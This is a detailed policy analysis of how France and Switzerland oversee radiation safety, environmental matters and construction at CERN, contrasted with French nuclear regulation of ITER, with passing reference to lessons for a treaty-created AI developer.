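Swiss and EU rules limit radiation workers to 20 mSv a year in category A and 6 mSv in category B. Most of CERN's radiation workers register no dose at all, and nobody reached 5 mSv in any year from 2006 to 2015, according to the dose distribution published by Forkel-Wirth and colleagues. Doses tend to be higher when the accelerators are off, because that is when people work close to radioactive equipment. During the long shutdown in 2014, one person out of 9,580 exceeded CERN's own target of 3 mSv. In 2015, after the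 shutdown, only two people out of 9,814 received 1 mSv or more. CERN still uses the target and aims to keep the number of people who exceed it as low as reasonably possible.

ASN reported that 92.7% of monitored workers in France stayed below 1 mSv in 2023. At CERN, the share was already about 98% in 2014. This rough comparison suggests that letting CERN write its own rules has not led to higher doses for its workers. It does not show that CERN's rules are better than French ones, because the French figure covers very different kinds of work, including hospital radiology.

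The public record of visits is short. ASNR's report on 2025 describes two joint visits with the Swiss authorities. One covered the systems that control access to areas with a risk of exposure, and the other covered emergency management, including an exercise. The authorities found the practices satisfactory both times, as they had in 2023, when they reviewed transport and highly radioactive sources.

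Two visits a year can cover only a small part of a laboratory with hundreds of buildings. The word "satisfactory" also gives little detail about what the inspectors noticed or asked CERN to improve. The follow-up letters should contain those details, but the agreement does not require anyone to publish them, and ASN's page on the SPS listed only one in May 2024.

### A change that the French experts asked for

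In September 2022 ASN asked IRSN to examine how CERN estimates the dose that people outside its fence receive from stray radiation. Under the agreement, CERN can use only methods the authorities have approved. IRSN (2024) delivered its opinion on 12 March 2024.

For a new installation, CERN simulates how the beam will interact with the equipment and shielding and predicts where radiation outside will be highest. Once the installation is running, CERN compares the predictions with readings from its monitoring stations. It then estimates the yearly dose for nearly 80 groups of people who live, work or spend time nearby, with separate figures for adults, ten-year-olds and one-year-olds. CERN assumes that these people are always there and that buildings do not shield them. If the nearest station measures less than 0.01 mSv a year, CERN uses that figure unchanged. If it measures more, CERN corrects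 for the distance between the station and the people.

IRSN found the method satisfactory and noted that CERN chose its groups in line with French practice. But it thought CERN had left out a realistic case: people living nearby who might regularly walk or run along the fence, including stretches far from any of the 80 groups, where the radiation could be stronger. IRSN concluded that CERN should include these people.

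The effect on the results is probably small, since a runner passes the fence in minutes, while residents in the model never leave. Still, the reviewers examined the assumptions behind CERN's figures as well as whether the total was under the limit. They compared those assumptions with French practice, which is roughly how the test of equivalence is meant to work.

What happened next is less clear. IRSN was advising ASN, and ASN would have had to make the request to CERN. CERN dates the host states' endorsement of its dose models to April 2023, eleven months before IRSN gave this opinion. IRSN had already examined CERN's method for radioactive releases into air and water in a 2021 review, and the endorsement may have rested partly on that. CERN's environment report mentions the endorsement but not the walkers and runners. IRSN and ASN merged to form ASNR on 1 January 2025 (ASNR, 2026), so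 the experts who review CERN's methods and the officials who make requests to CERN now belong to the same organization.

### How well the method works

Equivalence is unusually easy to test in radiation protection because the rules on all sides have a common origin. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an expert body, recommends principles and dose limits. The IAEA's safety standards and the Euratom directives build on its work, and national regulations follow these in turn. Switzerland does not belong to Euratom, but its dose limits for workers are the same as the EU's. An annex to the CERN agreement lists the main texts, including ICRP's 2007 recommendations, the IAEA's basic safety standards and several Euratom directives. When an authority compares a CERN rule with its own regulations, the two are often versions of the same text, with limits in the same unit.

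The three parties can also update the annex at a tripartite meeting to reflect new standards, whereas amending the agreement itself requires the full procedure for approving a treaty. The original list included a 1996 Euratom directive, and by 2016 CERN was working from the 2013 directive that replaced it.

Equivalence is harder to judge when a rule assigns responsibility for a person, because dose measurements cannot show whether the responsible institution is meeting its obligations. National systems usually give employers duties toward workers exposed to radiation, but most researchers at CERN are employed elsewhere. In 2016 Forkel-Wirth and colleagues reported that CERN had clarified these responsibilities for contractors and was about to do so for Swiss and EU universities. The problem remained unsolved for institutes in other countries.

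The authorities also lack powers at CERN that they have elsewhere. Bois (2025), in *Présentation institutionnelle de l’ASNR*, lists ASNR's usual tools as decisions, binding requirements, inspections and, if necessary, sanctions, and includes research laboratories among the places it oversees. ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l’inspection du 30 juillet 2025* (2025) describes an unannounced inspection of a French state laboratory in Paris that studies and restores museum objects, six days after a reported radiation event. ASNR can also use its ordinary powers at ITER, because French nuclear safety law applies there. At CERN it cannot impose a fine or order a change, and the agreement gives it no right to arrive without notice. Even the extra visits would need CERN's consent, because the agreement preserves the site's inviolability.

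The good results do not prove that these powers are unnecessary. Public doses are low partly because an accelerator's stray radiation stops when the beam does, so they might have stayed low under weaker supervision. Visits on agreed dates and themes also give CERN time to prepare. They can show that CERN has sound procedures, but are less likely to reveal that people ignore them on an ordinary day.

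The lack of fines is probably a smaller problem than the lack of unannounced visits. CERN's member states would end up paying any fine, so France and Switzerland would pay part of the fines they imposed. The authorities can put more useful pressure on CERN through permits, waste routes and the accreditation of its dosimetry service, but none of these makes up for the lack of unannounced visits. The instruments at the fence would detect a rise in radiation outside, but not a propped-open door to a restricted tunnel.

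## Nuclear safety at ITER under French law

ITER follows French nuclear law and needs French permission for major steps, whereas CERN writes its own radiation rules. ITER's founders also let French inspectors arrive unannounced, which they cannot do at CERN. ITER is building a tokamak, a ring-shaped steel chamber in which magnets will hold hydrogen at more than 100 million degrees Celsius while its nuclei fuse and release energy. Part of the fuel will be tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and neutrons from the reaction will make the surrounding metal radioactive.

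### What the seven members accepted

Article 14 of the ITER Agreement, the organization's founding treaty, requires ITER to "observe applicable national laws and regulations of the Host State", France, on nuclear safety, radiation protection, licensing, nuclear materials, the health and safety of workers and the public, the environment, and security against malicious acts. ITER's members are Euratom, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU's Official Journal published the treaty with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006).

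The treaty does not limit ITER's obligations to French law as it stood in 2006. According to ASNR's *Les actualités réglementaires* (2026), France is revising its general rules for basic nuclear installations, which date from February 2012. ITER will presumably have to follow the new version, although six of its seven members do not help write it.

Several other articles reinforce this duty. Under Article 12(4), ITER's immunities "shall not diminish or affect" it. Article 7 makes the Director-General responsible for safety and for obtaining permits. It also forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but this rule is "without prejudice to Article 14", so ITER cannot reject a French safety order as interference. The ITER Council cannot decide a matter related to Article 14 without the agreement of Euratom, the "Host Party", so the other six members cannot outvote Euratom on safety.

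French safety law applies at ITER and French officials may check compliance, but Article 12(4) leaves ITER's immunity from jurisdiction in place. The headquarters agreement, published in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008), lists the exceptions to this immunity. They include road accidents and the enforcement of certain arbitration awards, but not breaches of nuclear safety law. A French court could try ITER for such a breach only if the ITER Council voted unanimously to waive the immunity, so any one member can block a prosecution.

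The headquarters agreement gives French authorities inspection powers that they can use without going to court. The authorities and the Director-General agree on periodic inspection programs, which set a minimum and maximum number of planned and unannounced visits. For nuclear safety, the range is initially five to ten a year. In its 2008 report on the agreement, the French Assemblée nationale attributed the minimum to ITER being both a scientific experiment and a nuclear reactor. The Director-General "is deemed" to have consented to every inspection in the program, so inspectors can enter without breaching the legal inviolability of the premises. If the authorities find an anomaly, they can make extra visits until both sides agree that ITER has fully corrected it. Labor inspectors enter under a separate protocol.

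An annex covers serious disagreements. If ITER and the authorities cannot agree on how to correct a breach within a set time, the authorities may impose precautionary measures and, in an emergency, order ITER to suspend operation. They can act at once if the risk is serious and imminent. At CERN, the authorities may only request a suspension.

The agreement's main text also gives ITER immunity from provisional administrative constraint, which is not fully consistent with the annex. The annex probably prevails because it is an integral part of the agreement and deals specifically with safety, but an explicit clause would have removed the doubt. Either side can take a dispute about the agreement to arbitration.

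### From the application to the hold points

ITER became a nuclear operator under French law on the day it applied for a construction license, according to Grammatico-Vidal. It submitted the application in 2010 with a preliminary safety report, which went to a public inquiry and then to a standing group of experts. In the report, ITER had to show how it would contain dangerous materials and protect people from radiation, including after a fire, an earthquake, a plane crash or a broken cooling pipe.

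On 9 November 2012, a French government decree authorized ITER to create basic nuclear installation 174. On 12 November 2013, ASN, the French nuclear safety authority, issued detailed requirements for its design and construction. These include hold points, which are stages that ITER may not begin until ASN has reviewed its evidence and approved. ASN has a year to review each file.

Hold points let a project start before its design is complete, but an early approval can limit later choices. In 2014 ASN let ITER pour the concrete slab that supports the tokamak, although the design of the equipment above it could still change. As a condition, ITER had to show before installation that the equipment would not overload the building. Meeting this condition became one of the main difficulties at the third hold point, which covers assembly of the tokamak inside the cryostat, the large vacuum container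 around it.

### Why ASN withheld its agreement in 2022

ITER applied to begin assembly on 1 February 2021. In a letter of 25 January 2022, ASN (2022) replied that it could not lift the hold point and that assembly could not begin. It had found problems with radiation, the building and the first parts of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber in which fusion will take place:

- ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its life than the maximum for which it was supposed to design the installation. Its radiation maps also failed to show that it could keep workers' exposure under control.
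- The design of the radiation shielding was unfinished, and the shielding is heavy enough to affect the structure that supports the tokamak.
- ITER's model of the building left out recent changes in weight, some combinations of loads, and a known defect: the base slab had separated from some of its earthquake bearings.
- The first two vessel sectors on site had the wrong dimensions, so ASN could not be sure that ITER's methods for welding and inspecting the joints would work.

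These problems were connected, because extra shielding might protect the workers but would also add weight to a slab that was already in place. ASN asked for a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, and for an explanation of how ITER would reconcile these aims if they conflicted. ITER would then have to submit a new file based on a finished design.

Perrier, who heads ITER's safety and quality department, described the letter in *The next step in ITER licensing* (2022) as a request for "some further clarifications". That was much too mild for a letter that questioned whether the parts of the design fitted together. ITER had itself reported some of the uncertainties, including how much radioactive material an accident could release. ASN's main contribution was to stop the project from moving on while these matters were unresolved.

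ASN had also urged ITER not to do anything with the defective sectors that would be hard to reverse. In May 2022, less than four months later, ITER lowered the first complete module into the assembly pit. A module consists of a 440-tonne vessel sector, two magnet coils and panels that shield the magnets from heat. According to slides ITER presented at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026), it then judged welding in the pit too challenging because of defects it already knew about. Teams had to lift the module back out and take it apart for repair, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In its report on 2022, ASN found "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER had handled some manufacturing defects, including those in the vessel.

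The episode also shows how much depends on the wording of a hold point. ASN had said that assembly could not begin, but it mentioned the lowering of the module in its report without calling it a breach. ASNR later wrote that three sectors were in the pit at the end of 2025 and that assembly still awaited its authorization. The authority seems to treat placing the modules as preparation and welding them together as assembly. This lets ITER work while it waits, but each module in the pit makes a refusal more expensive.

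### The 2024 plan and the new application

In 2024 ITER decided to line the vessel with tungsten instead of beryllium, a toxic metal. This removes almost all of the beryllium risk. ITER also changed the order of its experiments that year. It will begin with ordinary hydrogen, which involves no nuclear reaction, then use deuterium, a heavier, stable form of hydrogen, and only afterwards add tritium. ITER (2026) explains in its annual safety report that each phase should reduce the uncertainty in the assumptions behind the next one.

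The new plan also changes what ITER has to prove in advance. ITER had found it difficult to produce a conclusive safety case for the project's entire life. It now proposes to build the case in stages, using what it learns in one phase to justify the next. This makes sense for a machine with no close predecessor, but the members will have paid for most of it before they know whether France will allow the tritium phases. ASNR has begun discussing the necessary regulatory changes with ITER and expects a request to amend the 2013 requirements, with an analysis of how all the changes affect safety and the environment.

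According to ASNR's report on 2025, ITER planned to submit that request and a new assembly application in 2026. Work on the site has continued. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that ITER placed the seventh module in the pit on 25 and 26 November 2026. The last two should follow by the spring or early summer of 2027. ITER's *A summer of substantial progress* (2026) describes preparations for welding but mentions no authorization to begin it. The application may take some time to complete, since ASNR's decision of April 2026 set a deadline of spring 2027 for part of the evidence for the hold point.

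### What inspectors found in 2025

ASNR made five inspections at ITER in 2025, the minimum set by the original agreement. The inspectors looked at ITER's new safety organization, its supervision of contractors, and its work on the vessel, cooling, heating and fuel systems. About 6,000 people worked on the site that year, 1,311 of them ITER employees.

ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, concluded that ITER still had to improve the traceability of work important for safety, particularly the quality of its handling of deviations and the number of checks. When a part departs from its specification, the operator of a nuclear site must record the deviation, decide whether it matters and document its response. These records are part of the site's safety system. Once other equipment covers a weld, the record may be the only evidence that someone checked it. ASNR added that ITER had not finished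 reorganizing its safety teams and was paying too little attention to the combined effect of its many technical changes.

ITER's own report on the same year describes a "constructive and regular" dialogue with ASNR and stronger supervision. Both accounts can be true, but ASN had already criticized the handling of deviations in 2022. The weakness has therefore lasted at least three years, even though inspections identified it.

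The public can follow much of the oversight of nuclear safety at ITER. French law requires ITER to publish a safety report every year. ITER asks the local information commission for the Cadarache area for an opinion on the report, and the commission publishes its views. Inspection follow-up letters are also available, such as the one the French nuclear safety authority (ASN) wrote after an inspection on 24 November 2022. The authorities are not required to publish such letters for CERN.

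### Taking the vacuum vessel out of the pressure rules

Early in the project, ITER's vacuum vessel came under the French rules for nuclear pressure equipment, which build on an EU directive. These rules are meant to stop vessels from bursting, and they suit the usual type of fission power plant, where the greatest load on the reactor vessel comes from hot water under high pressure. ITER's vessel has cooling water between its two steel walls, but stronger forces come from the electromagnetic effects induced when the plasma, the hot gas inside, suddenly moves up or down.

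In a statement on the case, ITER (2026) called the old classification a product of fission practice. Director-General Pietro Barabaschi had made changing it a priority soon after taking office in 2022. He stressed that fusion machines needed their own technical standards, including limits on the size of weld defects. These limits matter a great deal because ITER has to weld its vessel together from nine huge sectors.

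The French environmental code excludes certain equipment from the pressure rules if pressure is not a significant factor in its design. On 5 March 2025 ITER asked the environment ministry to apply this exclusion, and in June the ministry passed the request to ASNR. ASNR's pressure-equipment department then asked its safety experts to compare the loads on the vessel.

ASNR's *Avis d'expertise n° 2025-00128 du 16 décembre 2025* (2025) only partly supported ITER. ITER had calculated that a violent plasma movement would deform the critical parts of the walls 4.43 times as much as the water pressure would. The experts objected that such a movement is very rare, whereas ITER's own guide called for a comparison under normal operating conditions. With a more ordinary plasma movement, the ratio fell to 2.7. They then asked for the stresses across the whole vessel and found that the electromagnetic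 loads were at least 2 times the pressure loads at irregular points, such as openings and joints, and 2.5 times elsewhere.

The experts also noted that one could argue the rules applied to the electromagnetic forces too, because ITER modeled these forces as an equivalent pressure and the rules do not specify what kind of pressure they cover. The equivalent pressure was about 13 bar, close to the water's normal 11 bar and below the 18 bar for which ITER designed the walls. The experts reported the ratios without recommending a decision.

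ITER told ASNR on 18 March 2026 that it had no comments on the draft decision. The public could comment from 25 March to 8 April, and ASNR decided on 14 April. Its *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) accepted that the pressure forces were small compared with the electromagnetic ones and did not object to the exclusion. The pressure load can reach half the electromagnetic load, so "small" understates it, and the American Nuclear Society's *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* goes further by calling it "negligible". The better argument for the decision is that the electromagnetic forces determine how strong the walls have to be, so rules written mainly to prevent bursting from water pressure focus on the wrong load.

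ASNR also replaced the old rules with conditions:

| What ITER must do | When |
|---|---|
| List the safety requirements for each part of the vessel, based on recognized codes or standards | Within 12 months of publication |
| Explain how it will manage the change from the old manufacturing rules | Within 12 months of publication |
| Analyze the safety effects of baking the vessel at a lower pressure and temperature | Within 12 months of publication |
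| Have an approved outside body check manufacturing, installation and repairs | During the work |
| Set a limit for weld defects that guards against sudden rupture | As part of the safety requirements |
| Submit a detailed maintenance and monitoring program | At least 12 months before the first experiments |

The outside body must already be authorized to check nuclear pressure equipment, so the same kind of specialist will continue to examine the welds. The vessel also remains a "protection-important component" under the general nuclear rules. For the vessel only, ITER now proposes technical requirements suited to its equipment and the authority judges whether they are good enough, which is similar in some ways to the arrangement at CERN.

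ITER could challenge the decision within two months before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, but had no reason to, since it had got what it asked for. ITER's immunity protects it from being sued but does not stop it from suing, and the ITER Agreement expressly gives it the capacity to bring legal proceedings. If ASNR refused a permit on poor grounds, ITER could therefore ask a French court to review the refusal, though it would presumably have to accept that court's authority over the case.

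The formal procedure took 13 months, which is quick for such a technical question, but the correction still came late. Seven of the nine sectors had reached the site by April 2026, and the last arrived that autumn, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The manufacturers had therefore made most of the vessel under the old classification, so the change will mainly help with welding the sectors together.

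Laws written for fission can also leave gaps. When Grammatico-Vidal wrote in 2009, the Paris Convention on nuclear liability did not cover fusion, because it defines nuclear fuel as fissionable material. The convention makes the operator liable without proof of fault but limits the amount, which lets insurers cover the risk. Without the convention, ITER must compensate victims to the extent that "the relevant law" makes it liable, and ITER keeps its immunity. An existing exception could resolve the problem with the pressure rules, but the convention's member states would have to amend it to cover fusion.

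### Whether the price was worth paying

A 2008 Assemblée nationale report gave 2016 as the expected start of ITER's operation. In 2026, the vessel is still unassembled. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors put Europe's share of the cost at €25.8 billion in October 2025, an increase of €4.2 billion.

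French regulation did not cause most of this. In 2022 ITER found cracks in the cooling pipes of its thermal shields and discovered that the vessel sectors had the wrong dimensions. Contractors had to remove about 11 kilometers of pipe and finished repairing the shields only in July 2026. Repairs to the edges of the sectors ended in September. ITER could hardly have welded the vessel much earlier, even with ASN's full agreement. If ASN had approved assembly in 2022, ITER might have discovered the welding problem with more of the machine in place.

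French procedure has been slow on smaller matters. In February 2022 ITER applied for permission to take in water and discharge non-radioactive effluent during construction. ASN wanted more information, and ASNR was still reviewing a new application in 2025. That review led ITER to request a change to the installation's legal boundary, which required a government decree. ASNR (2026) approved the draft decree in February 2026, four years after the first application. These steps concern rainwater and drains, and it is hard to see why ITER's seven members should have to wait for a decree to change the boundary.

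France's power over the project is a more lasting drawback. Europe pays 45.6% of construction costs and each of the other six members pays 9.1%, but a French authority decides when their equipment may go into service. French requirements also affect factories abroad, because the members supply most of the parts themselves and ITER has to show that those parts comply. A member that thought France was abusing its position could ask for consultation and mediation under the ITER Agreement, but could go to arbitration only if the other side agreed. ITER itself, however, can demand arbitration under the headquarters agreement.

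ITER must build up a fund for dismantling the installation. If a change in French law increases the required amount, France must pay the increase, unless the change follows new international standards. This discourages France from tightening its rules at its partners' expense. The annex has no similar provision for construction or operation, where a new French requirement could cost far more.

So far, there is little sign that France has used its regulator against its partners. France also has a reason to be too lenient, because it worked hard to win ITER, has spent heavily to host it and wants it to succeed. ASN's refusal in 2022 embarrassed the project, which is good evidence that the regulator has not been too lenient. A body reporting to the ITER Council would have found it harder to refuse, since the members represented on the Council were paying for the delay.

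It is unclear whether this has earned ITER more public trust. The public inquiry, annual reports and published inspection letters give people near the site more information to judge it by than CERN's neighbors have. However, the consultation on the vacuum vessel lasted only two weeks and began after ITER had seen the draft. ASNR's decision mentions the results of the consultation but doesn't describe them.

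## Environmental rules and building permission at CERN

ITER spent four years seeking French approval for its rainwater and drains. CERN also releases rainwater and cooling water into local streams, but it tests this water against its own criteria and sends the results to the French and Swiss authorities every quarter. It has much less freedom to build, because all its construction in Switzerland needs a permit under Swiss law.

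### Water, noise, waste and chemicals

CERN's Safety Policy covers the environment as well as workers' health, radiation and the safe operation of its machines. Each department is responsible for preventing environmental accidents in its own area, and CERN's health, safety and environment unit monitors compliance. An internal board proposes environmental targets, which the directors and department heads approve. According to CERN's *Environment Report 2023–2024*, the laboratory's rules take account of French, Swiss and EU regulations, and its criteria for waste water comply with those of the host states.

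CERN has given two accounts of what happens when it has no rule of its own. According to CERN's *Management Approach*, a chapter of the same report, national laws then apply "on a territorial basis". On its website, CERN writes that it adopts "the most relevant regulation of the two Host States".

If CERN began storing a new coolant at Prévessin, its main campus in France, and had no rule on storing it, French law would apply, according to the report, because the coolant would be in France. According to the website, CERN could choose the Swiss rule if it thought that rule more relevant, and would follow the rule only because CERN had adopted it. The report's wording fits the territorial view of host-state law, while the website's is closer to the treaty-only view. Both descriptions are CERN's own, so a host state that wanted its law to fill such gaps would be safer with a clause in an agreement.

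In 2007 CERN set up a tripartite environment committee with the Canton of Geneva and the Prefecture of Ain, which represents the French state in the neighboring department. The committee deals with environmental matters other than radiation, and CERN uses it to discuss noise and water measurements with local officials. It holds two plenary meetings a year, with technical meetings in between.

The committee is based on a memorandum of cooperation, whereas the 2010 radiation agreement is a treaty with two national governments. Such a memorandum usually records how the parties intend to work together and gives none of them a right to enforce it. CERN describes the committee as a place to coordinate and exchange information, and mentions no power to approve CERN's rules, visit its installations or take a dispute to arbitration. The radiation agreement provides for all three.

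If the canton of Geneva thought CERN was releasing too much zinc into the Nant d'Avril, a small river near the Meyrin site, it could raise the matter at the next meeting. If CERN disagreed, the canton would probably have to ask the Swiss government to invoke the headquarters agreement. CERN plans to cut the zinc it releases into the river by 90% by 2030, but it set this target itself and could presumably relax it.

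The looser arrangement also has advantages. It brings CERN together with the local authorities that hear from its neighbors, and the two sides can take up a new problem without amending a treaty. For example, CERN agreed a noise policy with the authorities and published it in 2019. The policy limits noise at the edge of CERN's sites to 3 decibels above the level measured in 2018.

### What went wrong in 2023 and 2024

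CERN set its first environmental targets in 2020. They run to the end of the accelerators' current operating period, which CERN expected in mid-2026.

| Subject | CERN's target | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Water use | At most 3,651 million liters a year | 2,895 million liters |
| Electricity use | At most 1,317 GWh a year | 1,290 GWh |
| Direct greenhouse gas emissions | At most 138,300 tonnes of CO2 equivalent | 170,024 tonnes |
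| Noise at the site perimeter | At most 70 decibels by day and 60 at night | Typically 50 by day and 45 at night |
| Recycling of non-hazardous waste | Steady increase from 56% in 2018 | 76% |

CERN had promised to cut direct emissions by 28% from the 2018 level but had achieved a cut of about 11%, so emissions were still 23% above the target. The gases it is trying to replace include sulfur hexafluoride, a powerful greenhouse gas that it uses in its detectors. The target is internal, so no outside authority can penalize CERN for missing it.

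CERN measures noise every year at 70 locations. During the two years, it found excessive noise at three of them and received four complaints. Its engineers look for the source by comparing the noise with the operating times of machines, then design a remedy and measure again. Three of the complaints concerned electrical equipment, and CERN responded by putting up concrete blocks originally meant for radiation shielding. The fourth concerned cooling equipment that was noisy in hot weather. CERN was considering replacing it during the next long shutdown, so those neighbors may have had to wait for years. CERN sends its noise reports to the local authorities and presents them to the tripartite committee.

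The most serious event was a "significant" leak in the water distribution network, caused by drilling. CERN has procedures for notifying the authorities and emergency services of such incidents, and it resolved this one with local services. CERN reports that no event in the period led to a fine or other sanction. This is weak evidence of good performance, because an authority could hardly have fined CERN unless CERN waived its immunity. CERN also does not say when the leak happened or how much water was lost, so outsiders cannot judge how serious it was.

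Some older facilities lack basins to catch chemical spills before they reach a river. Sabrina Schadegg, who leads CERN's environmental prevention section, acknowledges in the report that small incidents can therefore occur. CERN finished a new 3,000-cubic-meter basin at Prévessin in 2023 and tested a new emergency procedure in a large exercise the following summer. It is also replacing transformers that contain oil. By March 2025, this had removed more than 100 of the roughly 1,800 cubic meters of oil on its sites in 2023.

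CERN's records of chemicals and waste have gaps. Its online register of chemicals had more than 3,000 validated entries at the end of 2024, but users had recently checked only about 1,400 of them. The waste figures include only part of what construction contractors produce. The contractors must dispose of their own waste under French or Swiss regulations and report it to CERN, which is still trying to improve the data.

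AFNOR, the French standards body, audits CERN's energy management every year. CERN accepts these audits to keep its certification under an international standard. AFNOR can refuse the certificate, but it has no public authority over the site.

### Why CERN needs permission to build

CERN does not own all the land it uses. The Swiss Confederation has given it building rights over 71 hectares in the canton of Geneva, but 60 of these are closed to construction. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Message concernant la modification de la loi fédérale* (2024), those 60 hectares are mainly farmland and forest, and most are on the canton's inventory of protected arable land. CERN would like to use some of this land for experiments, access roads and storage.

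To build in Switzerland, CERN needs three decisions under cantonal law. First, the canton must include the project in its structure plan, which sets the broad use of land across its territory. Next, a land-use plan must allow building on the plot. Finally, CERN needs a building permit. In the most complex cases, this takes about eight years. The Federal Council considered that too slow for a laboratory that competes internationally, and feared that local planning constraints could delay research important to all of Europe.

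In its instructions for construction contractors, CERN states that they must obtain some permits from outside bodies, such as the building police and Suva, the Swiss accident insurer.

Building permission is a stronger control than the environment committee because the authority decides before construction starts. It can withhold the permit without entering CERN's premises or taking CERN to court. CERN could in theory build without a permit, but it would be building on the Confederation's land, and its contractors would be breaking Swiss law.

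### The new federal procedure

The canton of Geneva asked the federal government to take over building permission for CERN's largest projects. The Federal Council agreed in December 2021 and proposed a change to the federal law on research and innovation. Parliament adopted the change on 27 September 2024, a step that CERN's *Switzerland* calls "an important milestone". The deadline for forcing a referendum passed without one.

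As of late 2026, the new procedure is not yet in force. The State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SEFRI), which will approve the plans, intended it to start in 2026, according to its *Rapport explicatif* (2025), but postponed it to 2027 in a note of 29 June 2026. Geneva's government, the Conseil d'Etat de Genève, attached this note to its *Réponse du Conseil d'Etat à la question écrite de Philippe de Rougemont* (2026), an answer to a member of the cantonal parliament. Until the law takes effect, CERN has to use the cantonal procedure.

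The reform replaces the three cantonal steps with two federal ones. The first is a sectoral plan, which the federal government uses to coordinate projects that have a large effect on land and the environment. The plan for CERN covers only Swiss territory and binds the authorities, but SEFRI notes that it creates no new powers. The second is plan approval, which takes the place of a building permit. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ordonnance concernant la procédure d'approbation des plans*, a draft from 2025, and SEFRI's report on it describe how a large project would proceed:

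1. SEFRI checks whether the project belongs in the sectoral plan. If so, it cannot approve the project until the plan treats its coordination with other land uses as settled.
2. CERN may ask for a preliminary examination, in which it has to justify the project and its location.
3. CERN submits the full application, including an environmental impact report, a report on climate effects, and measures for fire protection and evacuation.
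4. The public has 30 days to inspect the plans and object. The canton and the relevant federal authorities give their opinions.
5. SEFRI approves or rejects the project. Its approval includes all the other permits that federal law requires.
6. Opponents can appeal to the Federal Administrative Court and then to the Federal Supreme Court.

Federal environmental law still applies in full. SEFRI must take cantonal law into account, but only if it does not hinder the project disproportionately. If CERN cannot buy the necessary land or rights by agreement, the law allows expropriation. This procedure does not cover radiation protection, which remains subject to homologation.

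It is less clear which projects the canton will keep. The Federal Council's message to parliament gives the federal government responsibility for any project that enlarges CERN's built-up area "or" has strategic importance, but SEFRI's report joins the two conditions with "and". A new detector cavern beneath land CERN has already built on could meet only the second condition, so it would go to SEFRI if either condition is enough and to the canton if both are required. The message gives such a cavern as an example of a strategic project, which suggests that parliament had the broader reading before it. Renovations and modest extensions stay with the canton under either reading.

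After construction, CERN must certify that the building matches the approved plans. SEFRI may check this at CERN's expense and may order CERN to correct or remove anything built without approval. The draft has no provision reconciling these powers with CERN's immunities. SEFRI's inspectors would presumably need the Director-General's consent to enter. If CERN ignored an order, the headquarters agreement would prevent the authorities from demolishing the building themselves. The ordinance or an exchange of letters could specify when CERN will admit inspectors.

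SEFRI also has an interest in CERN's success. *How Switzerland is preparing for the future of particle physics* (Stocker, 2026) reports that SEFRI is contributing about 4.7 million Swiss francs in 2025–2028 to a program that develops magnets and other technology for CERN's proposed next collider. The courts can correct an overly lenient approval only if someone appeals.

The Federal Council does not want the reform to set a precedent. One canton suggested extending the sectoral plan to other research bodies across Switzerland, but the Council limited it to CERN and explicitly excluded other intergovernmental organizations. An AI developer created by treaty that wanted to build on farmland near Geneva would therefore need the three cantonal decisions, unless parliament passed a law for it too. Its founders could save years by making sure, before they sign a headquarters agreement, that the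 land they choose is already open to construction.

### What the Future Circular Collider would need

CERN wants to build a new accelerator, the Future Circular Collider, in a tunnel about 91 kilometers long under France and Switzerland. The collider's first stage would start operating in the mid-2040s. *Projet FCC* (Galand, 2026) puts the cost at €16 billion. The CERN Council, made up of 25 member states, will probably decide in 2028 whether to build it.

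France requires a public debate first. In November 2025 the Commission nationale du débat public (2025), the French body that organizes debates on major projects, ordered one because of the collider's significant effects on the environment and land use. It appointed David Chevallier to chair the debate and coordinate it with the Swiss consultation. The collider needs a new power connection, so CERN prepared the debate file with RTE, the French grid operator. The Commission nationale du débat public (2026) found the file sufficiently complete and set the debate for 2 June to 1 October 2026.

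Even after the debate, a project of this size would normally need an impact assessment and then a public inquiry under French environmental law before the authorities could approve construction. CERN is not ready for that stage because it is studying the tunnel's exact route and what to do with the excavated rock until 2028. The debate therefore took place while the project's local effects were partly unknown. More consultation is due in 2027 and 2028. France and Switzerland are also parties to the Espoo Convention (1991), which requires a state to consult its neighbor about projects likely to cause significant environmental harm across the border.

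In Switzerland, SEFRI would have to add a document on the collider to the sectoral plan, with further public consultation, and then run the plan approval procedure. A separate consultation took place between May and October 2026, with joint events on cross-border subjects.

In France an independent commission set the rules and timetable for these discussions, while in Switzerland CERN organized the consultation itself. De Rougemont, whose question prompted the Geneva government's answer, objected that the promoter of a project should not run the consultation on it. The Conseil d'Etat replied that developers in Geneva are always responsible for consultation, whether on an apartment block or major infrastructure. Two independent experts monitored the process and were to write the final analysis, and a consulting firm evaluated the process as it went along. CERN paid for the process in both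 countries.

The experts' report will be public, but the canton cannot make CERN submit it to the member states before they vote. The Conseil d'Etat pointed out that Switzerland has a seat on the CERN Council. Anyone in Geneva who wants the Council to see the report must therefore rely on the federal government, which has already removed the project from the canton's control.

Opponents are trying to win back some local control. On 6 October 2026, a coalition of environmental and residents' groups launched an initiative to amend the canton's constitution, according to La Télé's *Initiative au CERN pour donner la parole aux Genevois sur le FCC* (2026). Under the amendment, voters would decide the canton's official opinion on every CERN construction project that needs a permit. The opinion would remain advisory, but the federal authorities might find it awkward to approve a tunnel that Geneva's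 voters had rejected.

France and Switzerland each have only one vote in the CERN Council, but the tunnel has to pass through both countries. If either refused permission for its part, CERN could not build the ring as planned, whatever the other members had decided. This power comes from each government's control over its land and does not depend on any special clause in the CERN Convention.

### Data centers

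CERN's closest equivalent to an AI training site is the data center it opened at Prévessin in February 2024. The power available to its computers can be expanded in three phases, up to 12 megawatts. CERN plans to reach the second phase, 8 megawatts, in 2027 or 2028 to provide enough computing for the upgraded Large Hadron Collider, which should start running in 2030.

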